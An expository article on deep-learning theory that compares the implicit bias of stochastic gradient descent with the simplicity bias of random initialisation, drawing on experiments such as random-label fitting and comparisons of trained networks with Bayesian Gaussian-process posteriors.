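# Which solutions neural networks reach: the bias of stochastic gradient descent and the bias of the initialisation

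## What is being compared, and how one would tell the two apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object in each. A network with a million weights can usually match all its training examples in an enormous number of ways, which give different answers on new photographs. Most of these ways do no better than guessing on a new photograph, yet the networks people train in practice tend to predict well. There are two broad explanations. One is that the training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), steers towards the solutions that predict well. The other is that drawing the weights at random, over and over, and keeping only the draws that happened to fit the examples would produce networks that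 predict about as well as trained ones.

### How training works

In a classification task, the training set S is a list of pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i is an input and y_i is its correct label. The training error of a network is the fraction of these inputs that it labels wrongly. The true risk is the probability that it wrongly labels a fresh input from the same source, and this is what matters when the network is used. Researchers estimate the true risk from the error on a test set, which they keep out of training, and say that a network generalises if this error is low.

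Training error changes in jumps as the weights change, so it gives a training procedure no slope to follow. Training therefore works on a smoother quantity, the loss, which is large when the outputs are far from the correct labels and falls towards zero as they come closer. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out the direction in which the loss falls fastest, takes a short step that way and repeats. It heads for a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. SGD does the same with a cheaper estimate of the direction, which it takes from a small random batch of training examples. If θ stands for the full list of weights, one step is

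θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L_B(θ_old)

where L_B is the average loss on the batch B, ∇ denotes the gradient (the direction of steepest increase), and η, the learning rate, scales the length of the step. The batch size is the number of examples in B. Because each batch is a random sample, the steps of SGD are noisy. Full-batch gradient descent puts the whole training set into every step and so removes the noise while still following gradients.

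A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training set, which in practice usually means more weights than training examples. Many different settings of the weights then give zero training error, meaning that the network classifies every training example correctly.

### The random-label experiment

According to classical learning theory, a good fit to old data is a reason to expect good predictions on new data when the learning procedure chooses from a class of functions with limited capacity, meaning roughly a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the class could fit any labels, a good fit is no reason to expect good predictions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains this account for philosophers.

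In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether successful networks have limited capacity in this sense. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and a reduced version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1,649,402 weights. When trained on the correct labels with no added safeguard against overfitting, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Zhang and colleagues then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same network and SGD settings. The network again reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Fitting the random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

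They also varied the fraction of images given a random class. The networks always fitted the corrupted training set completely, and the test error rose steadily to about 90% as the fraction of corrupted labels increased. So a network can learn whatever regularity is left in the labels and memorise the exceptions in the same training run.

The same paper proves that a two-layer network can memorise any outputs for n distinct inputs of d numbers each with only 2n + d weights. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each hidden unit a threshold just before one of the projected points. The units switch on one after another along the line, so the first output weight can set the value at the first point, the second can correct the value at the second point without changing the first, and so on. For 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this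 comes to about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

The usual safeguards against overfitting do not account for the good predictions either. With random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05%, about three points higher than without them, and accuracy without them was already some 75 points above chance. The architecture, the optimiser and its settings were identical in the runs that generalised and the runs that did not, so no measure that depends only on these can distinguish the two outcomes. Something must favour the fits that generalise when the labels have a pattern.

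Counting shows how strong the required preference is. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits and looked at their answers on 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, ways to label those images odd or even, all compatible with a perfect score on the training set. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. The SGD-trained networks made 1.88 errors per hundred on average.

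Sterkenburg and colleagues separate two choices in any procedure that looks for the best fit: which functions it can express, and how it breaks ties among functions that fit equally well. They place tie-breaking under optimisation, because in deep learning SGD returns one particular answer. Zhang and colleagues use a linear model as a comparison, and it shows how a training procedure can break ties without an explicit rule for doing so. When there are n data points with more than n features each, infinitely many weight vectors w give predictions that match all n labels. Each SGD step changes w by a multiple of one training input, so a run that starts at w = 0 can only reach linear combinations of the training inputs. Exactly one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the shortest of all the fitting vectors. This is an example of implicit bias, which means that the training procedure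 favours some fitting solutions over others even though the loss function does not.

The linear model proves that SGD itself can bias which solution is reached. But this bias may not be what makes large networks generalise, because random draws that fit the data might share it.

### The prior, the posterior and the optimiser distribution

Comparing SGD with random draws requires a probability distribution for each over the same set, which Mingard and colleagues take to be a set of functions. The parameter-function map, M, assigns to each setting θ of the weights the function f that the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For instance, exchanging two hidden units along with all their connections changes θ but not f.

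There are too many possible images to compare networks on all of them, so these experiments define a function as the list of labels a network gives to the training set and a fixed test set. All the functions of interest fit the training set, so they differ only on the test set. With 100 test images and two classes, each function can be written as a string of 100 zeros and ones. Two networks with the same string count as the same function, even if they disagree on every image outside the two sets.

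Let p(θ) be the initialisation distribution, the one from which training takes its random starting weights. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with weights from this distribution computes f before any training:

P(f) = ∫ p(θ) dθ, taken over all θ with M(θ) = f

*Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a plain-language post about this research, describes P(f) as the volume of weight space in which the network computes f, with regions counting for more where the initialisation samples more densely.

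The training data enter through an all-or-nothing likelihood. P(S|f) equals 1 if f(x_i) = y_i for every pair in the training set, and 0 if f gets even one of them wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the Bayesian posterior over functions:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit S. The posterior gives zero probability to every function that makes a training mistake and rescales the rest to sum to one. This preserves the ratio of probabilities between any two fitting functions, so any preference the posterior has among them was already in the prior. One can sample exactly from the posterior by drawing weights from p(θ) and keeping only those for which the network fits S, though this can take many draws. This method is guess and check, and P(S) is the fraction of guesses that pass.

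The optimiser distribution, P_SGD(f|S), is the probability that training from a random start ends at f:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫ p(θ_0) × Pr(SGD started at θ_0 on S ends at weights computing f) dθ_0

The probability inside the integral is over the random choice of batches. The definition also depends on when training ends. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped after the first epoch (one pass through the training set) in which the network classified every training example correctly, and they discarded runs that never reached that point. To estimate P_SGD(f|S), they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from fresh starting weights, and counted how often the networks produced each string of test labels.

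The test is then to compare P_SGD(f|S) with P_B(f|S). If the two agree, the prior explains why some functions that fit the data are favoured over others, and SGD is a fast way of finding what guess and check would have found. If they differ, training adds a further bias.

### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only three functions fit a training set and that their prior probabilities are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Random weights then fit the data with probability P(S) = 0.10, and dividing each prior by P(S) gives posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last two columns show two possible results of training 1,000 networks from random starts.

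| Function | Prior P(f) | Posterior P_B(f\|S) | Runs that agree with the posterior | Runs that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 580 | 200 |
| f2 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 310 | 200 |
| f3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 110 | 600 |

Exact agreement would mean counts of 600, 300 and 100. Counts of 580, 310 and 110 are consistent with sampling from the posterior, because a thousand true draws would differ from the expected counts by at least that much in more than a third of repeats. Counts of 200, 200 and 600 are too far off to be explained by chance. Training reached f3 six times as often as sampling from the posterior would, so some feature of the training procedure must be responsible.

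We cannot tell from the disagreeing counts which feature of stochastic gradient descent is responsible. It could be following gradients, which all forms of gradient descent do, or it could be the noise from small batches. Repeating the runs with full-batch gradient descent would help to separate the two. If the count for f3 stayed near 600, the noise would not be needed to explain it.

In real experiments, unlike in the three-function example, sampling can only estimate the probabilities of functions that come up often enough to be counted. Nearly all of the 10^30 possible labellings are so improbable that neither a million training runs nor a million random draws will produce them, and Mingard and colleagues could not measure P_SGD(f|S) for those. Such a comparison covers the functions that carry most of the probability, which are also the ones a user of the network is likely to encounter.

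### Weights, functions and test accuracy

One can ask about bias at three levels: the weight vector that training reaches, the function that vector computes, and the test accuracy of that function. Two procedures with the same distribution over weight vectors also have the same distribution over functions, and therefore over test accuracies. But a match in test accuracy does not imply a match in functions, nor does a match in functions imply a match in weight vectors.

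The example shows that mean accuracy can stay the same when the frequencies of the functions change. Suppose f1 and f2 each label 95% of test images correctly and f3 labels 60% correctly. The counts the posterior predicts, 600, 300 and 100, give a mean accuracy of 91.5%. Counts of 300, 600 and 100 give the same mean, although f2 appears twice as often as predicted and f1 half as often.

Something similar happens with real data. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. On the handwritten digits, the average test errors were similar, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.69% for the kernel, but SGD had about a one-in-three chance of reaching a function that the kernel never produced in ten million samples.

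Similarly, two procedures can agree on functions and still differ in their weights. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If such a network has no additive constants, doubling all the weights of one layer doubles the outputs and changes no classification. Two procedures can therefore return the same functions equally often while one always ends at much longer weight vectors. Matching random sampling at the level of weights is a far stronger requirement, because the end points of training would have to follow the posterior over weights. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, write this posterior as P(θ|S) = P(S|θ) P(θ) / P(S), where θ is the weights and S is the data. The main empirical finding in this debate is that SGD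 reaches functions roughly in proportion to their Bayesian posterior probability. This finding does not cover the density of weight vectors, though people sometimes restate it as if it did.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compares SGD with guess and check by average test accuracy. A difference in average accuracy implies that the two methods produce different distributions over functions in that experiment, but equal averages would not show that the distributions are the same.

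### The two roles of the initialisation

The initialisation distribution appears twice in the formulas above. In P(f), it determines the probability of each function. In P_SGD(f|S), it supplies the optimiser's starting point. Changing the initialisation can alter one of these without altering the other.

Peleg and Hein compared guess and check with SGD on LeNet, a small image network with ReLUs. They used only 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, few enough for guess and check to succeed, and collected 2,000 networks with zero training error for each method. When they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 82.8% for guess and check and 83.6% for SGD. Then they changed the scale of the starting weights. The accuracy of guess and check barely changed, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its classifications, and so doesn't change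 P(f). SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% with a better-chosen scale.

Their explanation is that large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny by the time the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients are tiny too, so SGD nearly stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to the training images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary. Although a gain of this sort comes from the initialisation, it would be misleading to credit it to the prior, because the prior over functions did not change.

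### Why networks generalise at all, and why some do so slightly better

Mingard and colleagues distinguish two questions. The first is why overparameterised networks generalise at all, when nearly all the functions that fit the data predict badly. The second is how changing the architecture or training settings can improve a network that already generalises fairly well. Much of the research on SGD concerns the second question. For example, they cite Keskar and colleagues, who found that training with small batches beat training with large batches by up to five percentage points, and connected this effect with the flatness of the minima. A five-point gain matters a great deal to an engineer, but it is small compared with the difference between guessing and 95% accuracy, and an explanation of the gain need not explain that larger difference.

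Mingard and colleagues also draw on existing comparisons of full-batch gradient descent with SGD. When full-batch training can be made to converge, it generalises nearly as well as SGD on this larger scale. They conclude that if the optimiser is the reason networks generalise at all, most of the effect must come from following gradients, and batch noise can add only a correction. The serious candidates for explaining the large effect are therefore the prior and the gradients.

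The two questions are harder to separate than they sound, because training can contribute too much to count as fine-tuning. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, guessing between two digits would score about 50%, random networks that fit the 16 training images score 82.8%, and well-initialised SGD scores 96.3%. Random sampling therefore accounts for about 33 of the 46 points between guessing and SGD, and training adds the other 13 or so.

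## How random initialisation favours some functions over others

Among functions that fit the training data, the posterior favours those with higher prior probability P(f), so guess and check can generalise only if the prior favours functions that predict well. With a uniform prior, its average test score would be the same as random guessing. The priors of ordinary networks are far from uniform. The most complete measurements of these priors come from networks small enough to list every function they can compute.

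### Sampling networks with seven binary inputs

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of binary inputs and returns 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible settings, so a string of 128 zeros and ones can specify a function of seven inputs by listing its output for each setting in numerical order. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one output, which can express almost all of these functions. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice in ten billion draws would be below one in a billion billion. In the experiment, many functions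 recurred, and their frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve. Gaussian and uniform weight distributions with several variances gave nearly the same pattern of frequencies.

When they ranked the functions from commonest to rarest, the frequency of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

which is a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable constants. It gives the commonest function a probability of about 1.1%. If the formula holds down to the last of the 2^128 ranks, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. That range is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws reveal almost nothing about functions much rarer than one in ten billion.

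Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often each function appeared in a sample of 100 million draws with its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads through a string and adds each new pattern it meets to a dictionary. A repetitive string such as 010101… needs few entries and an irregular one needs many, so the size of the dictionary measures complexity. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and with two measures of how readily the output changes when an input changes, so the pattern holds for more than one measure.

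They looked for the same pattern in a four-layer convolutional network by recording how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under 250 random settings of its weights. Because no labelling of that many images would recur often enough to count, they estimated the probability of each labelling with a neural network Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. On sets of ten handwritten digits, this approximation had agreed closely with counts from ten million draws of an ordinary network. Labellings with higher estimated probability had a lower critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of images that have a differently labelled input close by.

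### The bound from algorithmic information theory

Valle Pérez and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, its Kolmogorov complexity K. Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived an upper bound in 2018 for many kinds of rule that turn random inputs into outputs. Applied to the parameter-function map, it reads

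P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the description length of the function f in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the map and how one measures K, but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of description halves the largest probability a function can have, so ten extra bits lower it by a factor of about a thousand.

Such a bound holds because a probable output has a short description. If we know the map, we can work out the probability of every function, and a standard code then identifies a function f of probability P(f) with about log2(1/P(f)) bits. A program containing those bits and a description of the map can reconstruct f, so K(f) is at most log2(1/P(f)) plus the length of the map's description. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1 and b equal to that length. The description of the map covers the architecture and the initialisation distribution but not the values of the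 weights, so it can be short even for a network with millions of weights.

No procedure can compute K exactly for every string, because it would have to determine which short programs eventually stop and print the string, and Turing's halting problem rules out a general method for that. Experiments therefore use a computable substitute such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the constants a and b partly correct for the difference. A rough estimate of a is log2 of the number of possible functions, divided by the largest complexity value. For seven inputs, log2 of the number of functions is 128, and the largest Lempel-Ziv value in a big random sample was 179, so a is about 0.7.

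As Mingard and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 paper on Boolean functions, the rigorous result holds only for the true K, and only when K(f) is large. Its success with short strings and computable measures is an empirical finding. The bound implies that if a simple map is strongly biased, its high-probability outputs must be simple, but it does not prove that any map is biased. A map that gave every function probability 2^−128 would also satisfy the bound.

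The bound does not make every simple function likely. K(f) is small whenever f has a short description, even if that description has nothing to do with the map and random weights rarely produce f. The supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using Boolean functions with five inputs. The function whose 32 outputs are 1001 repeated eight times follows a very simple rule, since it returns 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal and ignores the other three. It never appeared in 100 million random networks.

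### The perceptron, where the bias can be proved

A bias provably exists even in the simplest network, the perceptron, which has no hidden layers. A perceptron with n binary inputs adds up the weights of the inputs that equal 1 and returns 1 if the total is above zero. Let t be the number of input settings, out of 2^n, for which it returns 1. Mingard and colleagues proved that if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the other weights are, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n.

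Their proof draws the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. The 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely, so it is enough to show that each gives a different t. One way to see this is to let N be the set of inputs whose weights are negative. The perceptron returns 1 when the sizes of its active positive weights add up to more than the sizes of its active negative weights. Adding the sizes of the inactive negative weights to both sides makes the right-hand side the total size of the weights in N, whatever the input. The left-hand side becomes the total for a set that depends on which inputs are active. Each of the 2^n settings of the inputs gives a different set, so every possible set occurs exactly once. Therefore t is the number of sets whose total exceeds that of N. Continuous weights give no ties, so the sets can be ranked by total. The largest has no set above it, the next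 has one, and so on down to the empty set, which has 2^n − 1. Each choice of N therefore gives a different t.

Suppose a perceptron has three inputs with weights 0.5, −0.8 and 1.1. Ignoring signs, the eight possible totals of these weights are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4. Five of them exceed 0.8, the size of the negative weight, so the perceptron returns 1 for five of the eight input settings.

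A perceptron of this kind always returns 0 when all its inputs are 0. A fair comparison is with functions that also do this but whose other seven outputs come from fair coin tosses. For these functions, t follows a binomial distribution.

| Settings with output 1 (t) | Probability for coin-toss functions | Probability for random perceptrons | Functions a perceptron can compute | Average probability of each |
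|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 3 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 12.5% | 6 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 12.5% | 6 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 12.5% | 6 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 12.5% | 6 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 3 | 4.2% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 1 | 12.5% |

Functions that nearly always return the same answer are few, and they share the same total probability as the more numerous functions that return each answer about half the time, so each of the few is more probable. The effect is modest with three inputs, but with seven, the function that always returns 0 has a probability of 1 in 128 under random weights, compared with 1 in 2^127 under coin tosses.

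This bias towards unequal numbers of zeros and ones, which Mingard and colleagues call low entropy, is narrower than a bias towards simplicity. The string 010101… is simple and has as many ones as zeros. But the two biases are connected, because a function that rarely returns 1 can be described by a short list of the inputs for which it does. From a bound on the length of such descriptions, they derived that a random perceptron with n inputs computes a function expressible with fewer than k logical connectives with probability greater than k/(n2^n). For seven inputs and k = 100, this is 11%. A function chosen uniformly from all 2^128 would have a formula that short about once in 270 million draws.

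They also found a bias among functions with the same t, in some cases clearly towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Unlike the theorem, this bias depends on the shape of the weight distribution, which affects its strength. They proved that, in the limit of infinite width, each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy.

### Weakening the bias in tanh networks

None of this shows that trained networks predict well because the prior favours simple functions. Showing that would require changing the prior and measuring the test error, but in ReLU networks the bias hardly changes when the weight distribution does. In their 2025 experiments, Mingard and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with tanh, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squashes large ones towards 1 or −1, so the scale of the weights matters. They drew each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard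 deviation σ_w/√N, where N is the width of the layer, and varied σ_w from 1 to 8.

When σ_w is small, the activity produced by two different inputs becomes more similar with each layer, a regime physicists call ordered. When σ_w is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where even similar inputs produce unrelated activity after enough layers. For tanh networks without additive constants, the border between the two regimes is at σ_w = 1. Mingard and colleagues show in their supplement that as width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin tosses. The prior over functions is then exactly uniform, so there is no simplicity bias.

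Their main networks had seven binary inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units. At σ_w = 1 the prior was close to that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 it was still heavily biased towards simple functions, and they estimate that the simplest were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^−K, the two cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. If P(f) falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), which doubles every ten bits and increases about a thousandfold over 100 bits. In the samples, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and rose steeply towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

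Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input settings and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random initialisations for each target function. They used advSGD, a variant of SGD that Valle Pérez and colleagues had adopted because plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this kind of task. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made significantly more test errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned more complex ones. In a related experiment with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, the two sets of solutions hardly overlapped. The σ_w = 1 networks reached solutions with a complexity of about 70 or less, and the σ_w = 8 networks reached solutions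 with a complexity of about 70 or more.

But changing σ_w also changes where the optimiser starts, and that alone could have raised the test error. The evidence that the prior matters comes from a calculation that does not involve the optimiser.

Suppose a function disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of all inputs. It fits m randomly chosen training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64 this is 27% if the function is wrong on 2% of inputs, but only 0.1% if it is wrong on 10%. Averaging Bayes' rule over training sets gives

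average P_B(f|S) ≈ P(f) (1 − ε(f))^m / average P(S)

There are far too many functions to evaluate this for each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity, K. For each K, they took the five functions with the smallest errors they had found, averaged (1 − ε)^m over them, and multiplied the average by P(K), the prior probability that a random network expresses a function of complexity K. The errors depend only on the target and the prior only on the network, and neither involves SGD.

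The predicted distributions over complexity matched the main features of those measured after training, for both values of σ_w, three targets and several sizes of training set. Using one or fifty functions at each complexity instead of five made little difference. This is good evidence that the change in the prior explains most of the change in what training found. However, the match is only between distributions over complexity. Function-by-function comparisons on image classifiers test the stronger claim that the predictions also hold for individual functions.

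For images, Mingard and colleagues could measure the prior but not the errors of all the competing functions. They trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with larger σ_w and with more layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. On the digits, random networks with σ_w = 2 also had a higher critical sample ratio than those with σ_w = 1. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the simpler prior shrank, as it had for Boolean functions.

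### Networks whose random functions are not simple

The tanh networks lost their simplicity bias only when their weights were unusually large, but in other designs the bias is weak or missing for different reasons. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined random networks that take two real numbers and return one. They evaluated each network on a regular grid, which turns its function into a greyscale image, and broke the image down into waves of different frequencies. Their main measure of complexity was the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave, which is low for smooth images and high for images that look like static. Measures based on polynomials and on Lempel-Ziv compression gave closely correlated results.

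Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity, at every depth and weight scale tested. Smoother activation functions similar to ReLU, such as GELU, gave similar results, though complexity rose slightly in deeper networks and with larger weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight scale. Layer width had no effect.

Teney and colleagues also tested components that designers usually justify by their numerical benefits in training. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity near its lowest level for every activation function, because they let the signal bypass the nonlinear steps. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a fixed mean and spread, removed the effect of weight scale. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.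 The simplicity of random networks therefore depends on particular components, and the most widely used architectures contain several that favour it.

Teney and colleagues built one network with no preference among frequencies. It has a single layer of sine functions whose fixed input weights cover every frequency evenly, and only the strengths and phases of the waves can vary. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found the result practically useless, which they attribute to the lack of a frequency preference. This is a counterexample to the idea that following gradients is enough to make any sufficiently flexible network generalise, though a single artificial architecture can't show how much gradient descent contributes in ordinary ones.

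### When the target is not simple

A prior that favours simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is itself simple. If all 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs were equally likely targets, the training labels would give no information about the labels of unseen inputs, and every learning method would average 50% accuracy on them. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorems. A method that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on some others. It can be only slightly worse on each, because nearly all functions are complex and the shortfall can be spread over them.

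Mingard and colleagues found that networks trained on the parity function, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, could do worse than chance on inputs they had not seen. Parity can be described in one sentence, but its output flips whenever any single input changes, so a network that tends to give similar inputs the same label will get it wrong. The rule that never appeared in 100 million random networks is parity applied to two of the five inputs, with the answers reversed. Both cases suggest that networks favour a kind of simplicity that overlaps with short description length but is not the same.

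One can also choose an architecture to suit a complex target. Teney and colleagues report that networks with a bias towards higher complexity can do better at modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after a division and so jumps repeatedly as the input grows. They found that a network's complexity at initialisation correlates strongly with its complexity after training. But they caution that matching the target's complexity is hardly sufficient, since random networks with the same complexity score can produce visibly different patterns.

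The evidence on whether the problems people care about have simple targets is indirect. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that the handwritten digits vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, although each image has 784 pixels, and that CIFAR-10 images vary along about 35 out of 3,072. These estimates cover only the images, and a simple set of images could still have complicated labels, as it does when someone assigns them at random. The good test scores of networks with simplicity-biased priors are a reason to think the labels are simple, but it would be circular to infer simplicity from the scores and then use it to explain them. The tanh experiments avoid this circularity for Boolean functions because the researchers chose the target and knew its complexity.

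Even a simple function with a low test error may be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. When a simple solution seems to work, it probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that happens to correlate with the right label in that dataset. Test images from the same source share the feature, so the test error stays low, and the failure appears only on images from other sources. The paper proposes using a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts. If the small network does well on a hard problem, the dataset probably contains one.

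## Trained networks set against Bayesian sampling, function by function

The tanh experiments compared predictions with trained networks only by the complexity of their functions, so they could hardly distinguish a function from its exact opposite, which has almost the same complexity. A stricter test is whether training reaches each individual function about as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues ran this test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2021). In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs on the odd-or-even task, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

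### Estimating the posterior without guess and check

A random network almost never classifies 10,000 images correctly, so Mingard and colleagues could not estimate the posterior by guess and check. They used the neural network Gaussian process instead.

Each output of a wide random network is a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so the network's outputs on any fixed set of images approximately follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs for images x and x′, determines this distribution. When two images have strongly correlated outputs, most random networks give them the same label. The kernel depends on the architecture and the initialisation distribution, and one can calculate it without building a network.

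Squared loss penalises the squared distance between each output and its target, here 1 or −1. For this loss the posterior has an exact formula. Let y be the list of training targets, and let K_SS, K_EE and K_ES hold the kernel values among the training images, among the test images, and between the two sets. The outputs on the test images then follow a Gaussian distribution with

mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)^(−1) y

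covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)^(−1) K_SE

where K_SE is K_ES with rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix and σ² = 0.002 allows a small mismatch on the training targets. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of 100 outputs from this distribution and converted each to a function by labelling positive outputs 1 and the rest 0. No gradient descent enters the calculation.

Most classifiers train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For this case they used the all-or-nothing likelihood, which requires only that the training outputs have the right signs. The posterior then has no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation, a standard method that approximates it with a Gaussian. The method also estimates the probability that a random network gives a chosen set of labels to a chosen set of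 images. They used it to estimate P(f) from the training and test images together and P(S) from the training images alone, then divided P(f) by P(S) to estimate P_B(f|S). This works even for functions far too improbable to turn up in a sample.

### Results on the handwritten digits

With squared loss, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks using SGD and compared them with the million posterior samples. The two collections shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions, out of about 10^30, held 90% of the probability under each method. For functions that both methods found often, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

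The 1.61% comes from the architecture, the initialisation distribution and the training labels, so predicting well on this task does not require following gradients. SGD-trained networks could still predict well for a different reason, but the match on individual functions makes this less plausible.

Sampling shows only the most probable functions. To see the rest of the posterior, Mingard and colleagues constructed functions with a chosen number of errors by flipping randomly selected test labels, and estimated their probabilities by expectation propagation. The average logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose. Their plain-language post, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, gives the full range as over 200 orders of magnitude. The decline has to be steep to outweigh the much larger number of functions with many errors. The estimates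 are rough, since they sum to about 0.1 over all functions instead of 1, but that error is small compared with a range of 200 orders of magnitude.

### Other data and other networks

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more two-class problems. The first used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, which they divided into two groups. In the second, an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The third used radar signals from the ionosphere, with 301 training examples. The review and radar experiments used 50 test examples each. The table gives the results with squared loss, where "shared" functions are those that appeared in both samples.

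| Task | Network and optimiser | Mean error after training | Mean error of posterior | Training runs ending at shared functions | Posterior samples giving shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Clothing | Convolutional with pooling, SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Film reviews | LSTM, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
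| Radar signals | Fully connected, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each weight separately. On the clothing images, a single function accounted for over 99% of both samples. The overlap was much weaker on the reviews, but those samples were small, with 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 posterior draws, so a rare function could easily appear in one and not the other. On the radar data, almost everything Adam reached was in the posterior sample, but more than half of the posterior draws were functions Adam never reached.

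The mean errors are close throughout, and neither method is consistently better. Even on the digits, which method has the lower error depends on the test set. With a different set of 50 images, SGD averaged 2.64% error and the posterior 3.22%.

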